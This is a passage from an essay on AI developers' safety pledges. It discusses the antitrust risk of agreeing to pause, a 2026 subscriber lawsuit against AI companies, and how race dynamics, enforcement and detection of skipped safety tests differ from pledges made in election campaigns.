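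Good intentions may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down for safety's sake. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. The Court held that competitors could not defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, and the AI developers would be making a similar argument.

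On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will presumably need to show more than similar public statements, since companies may lawfully reach the same view separately. But the suit makes it riskier for executives to discuss a pause with each other, or even to publicly offer to pause if rivals do too.

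Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would allow companies to talk about safety. Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. They could both be right, because companies can share test methods or hire auditors without agreeing to sell less, but a mutual pause could amount to such an agreement. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one and welcomed guidance from regulators. The argument against an exemption is that companies could use talks about safety to protect their profits or keep out smaller competitors.

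The September accord avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't limit what anyone may build or sell, but for the same reason it requires little of its signatories. A stricter promise, such as a version of the Massachusetts pledge that fined the first developer to release its next model, would invite a lawsuit.

### How far the comparison with elections goes

AI developers, like parties and platforms, have mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice. But developers compete under different conditions, some of which make restraint easier for them than for a campaign.

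Developers have no election day, so one that delays a release can still compete later. OpenAI, for example, withheld one model and released another within two months. Developers also have no known last round, so they avoid the backward reasoning that undermines cooperation before a final election. But their promises have to last much longer. The Massachusetts pledge had to last less than ten months, while Anthropic's lasted almost two and a half years before the company withdrew it.

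The AI market also has room for several profitable companies, so enmity should be lower than between two candidates for one seat. In the five-team example, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 60% to 20% when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. This advantage disappears if developers believe that the first to reach some decisive level of AI will win everything. Trump described the race with China in those terms on the day he signed the accord, saying there would be no "second place". Chinese developers have not signed it, so even if all six companies complied fully, they would still have competitors outside the agreement, as the German parties did with the AfD.

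Breaches are harder to detect here than in most election cases. Voters see a campaign's deepfake, but a developer can save time by cutting a test short in private, and the public may learn of it only from leaked emails or an accident. In the worked example, p is likely to be lower for a skipped test than for a televised fake, and the external auditors will raise it only if they can see the tests and are free to report what they find.

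A developer would share in any disaster its model caused, while a candidate can win with a fake and leave the opponent to bear most of the damage. The developer therefore has some reason to take precautions even without a pledge, though less than the public would want, because most of the harm would fall on other people.
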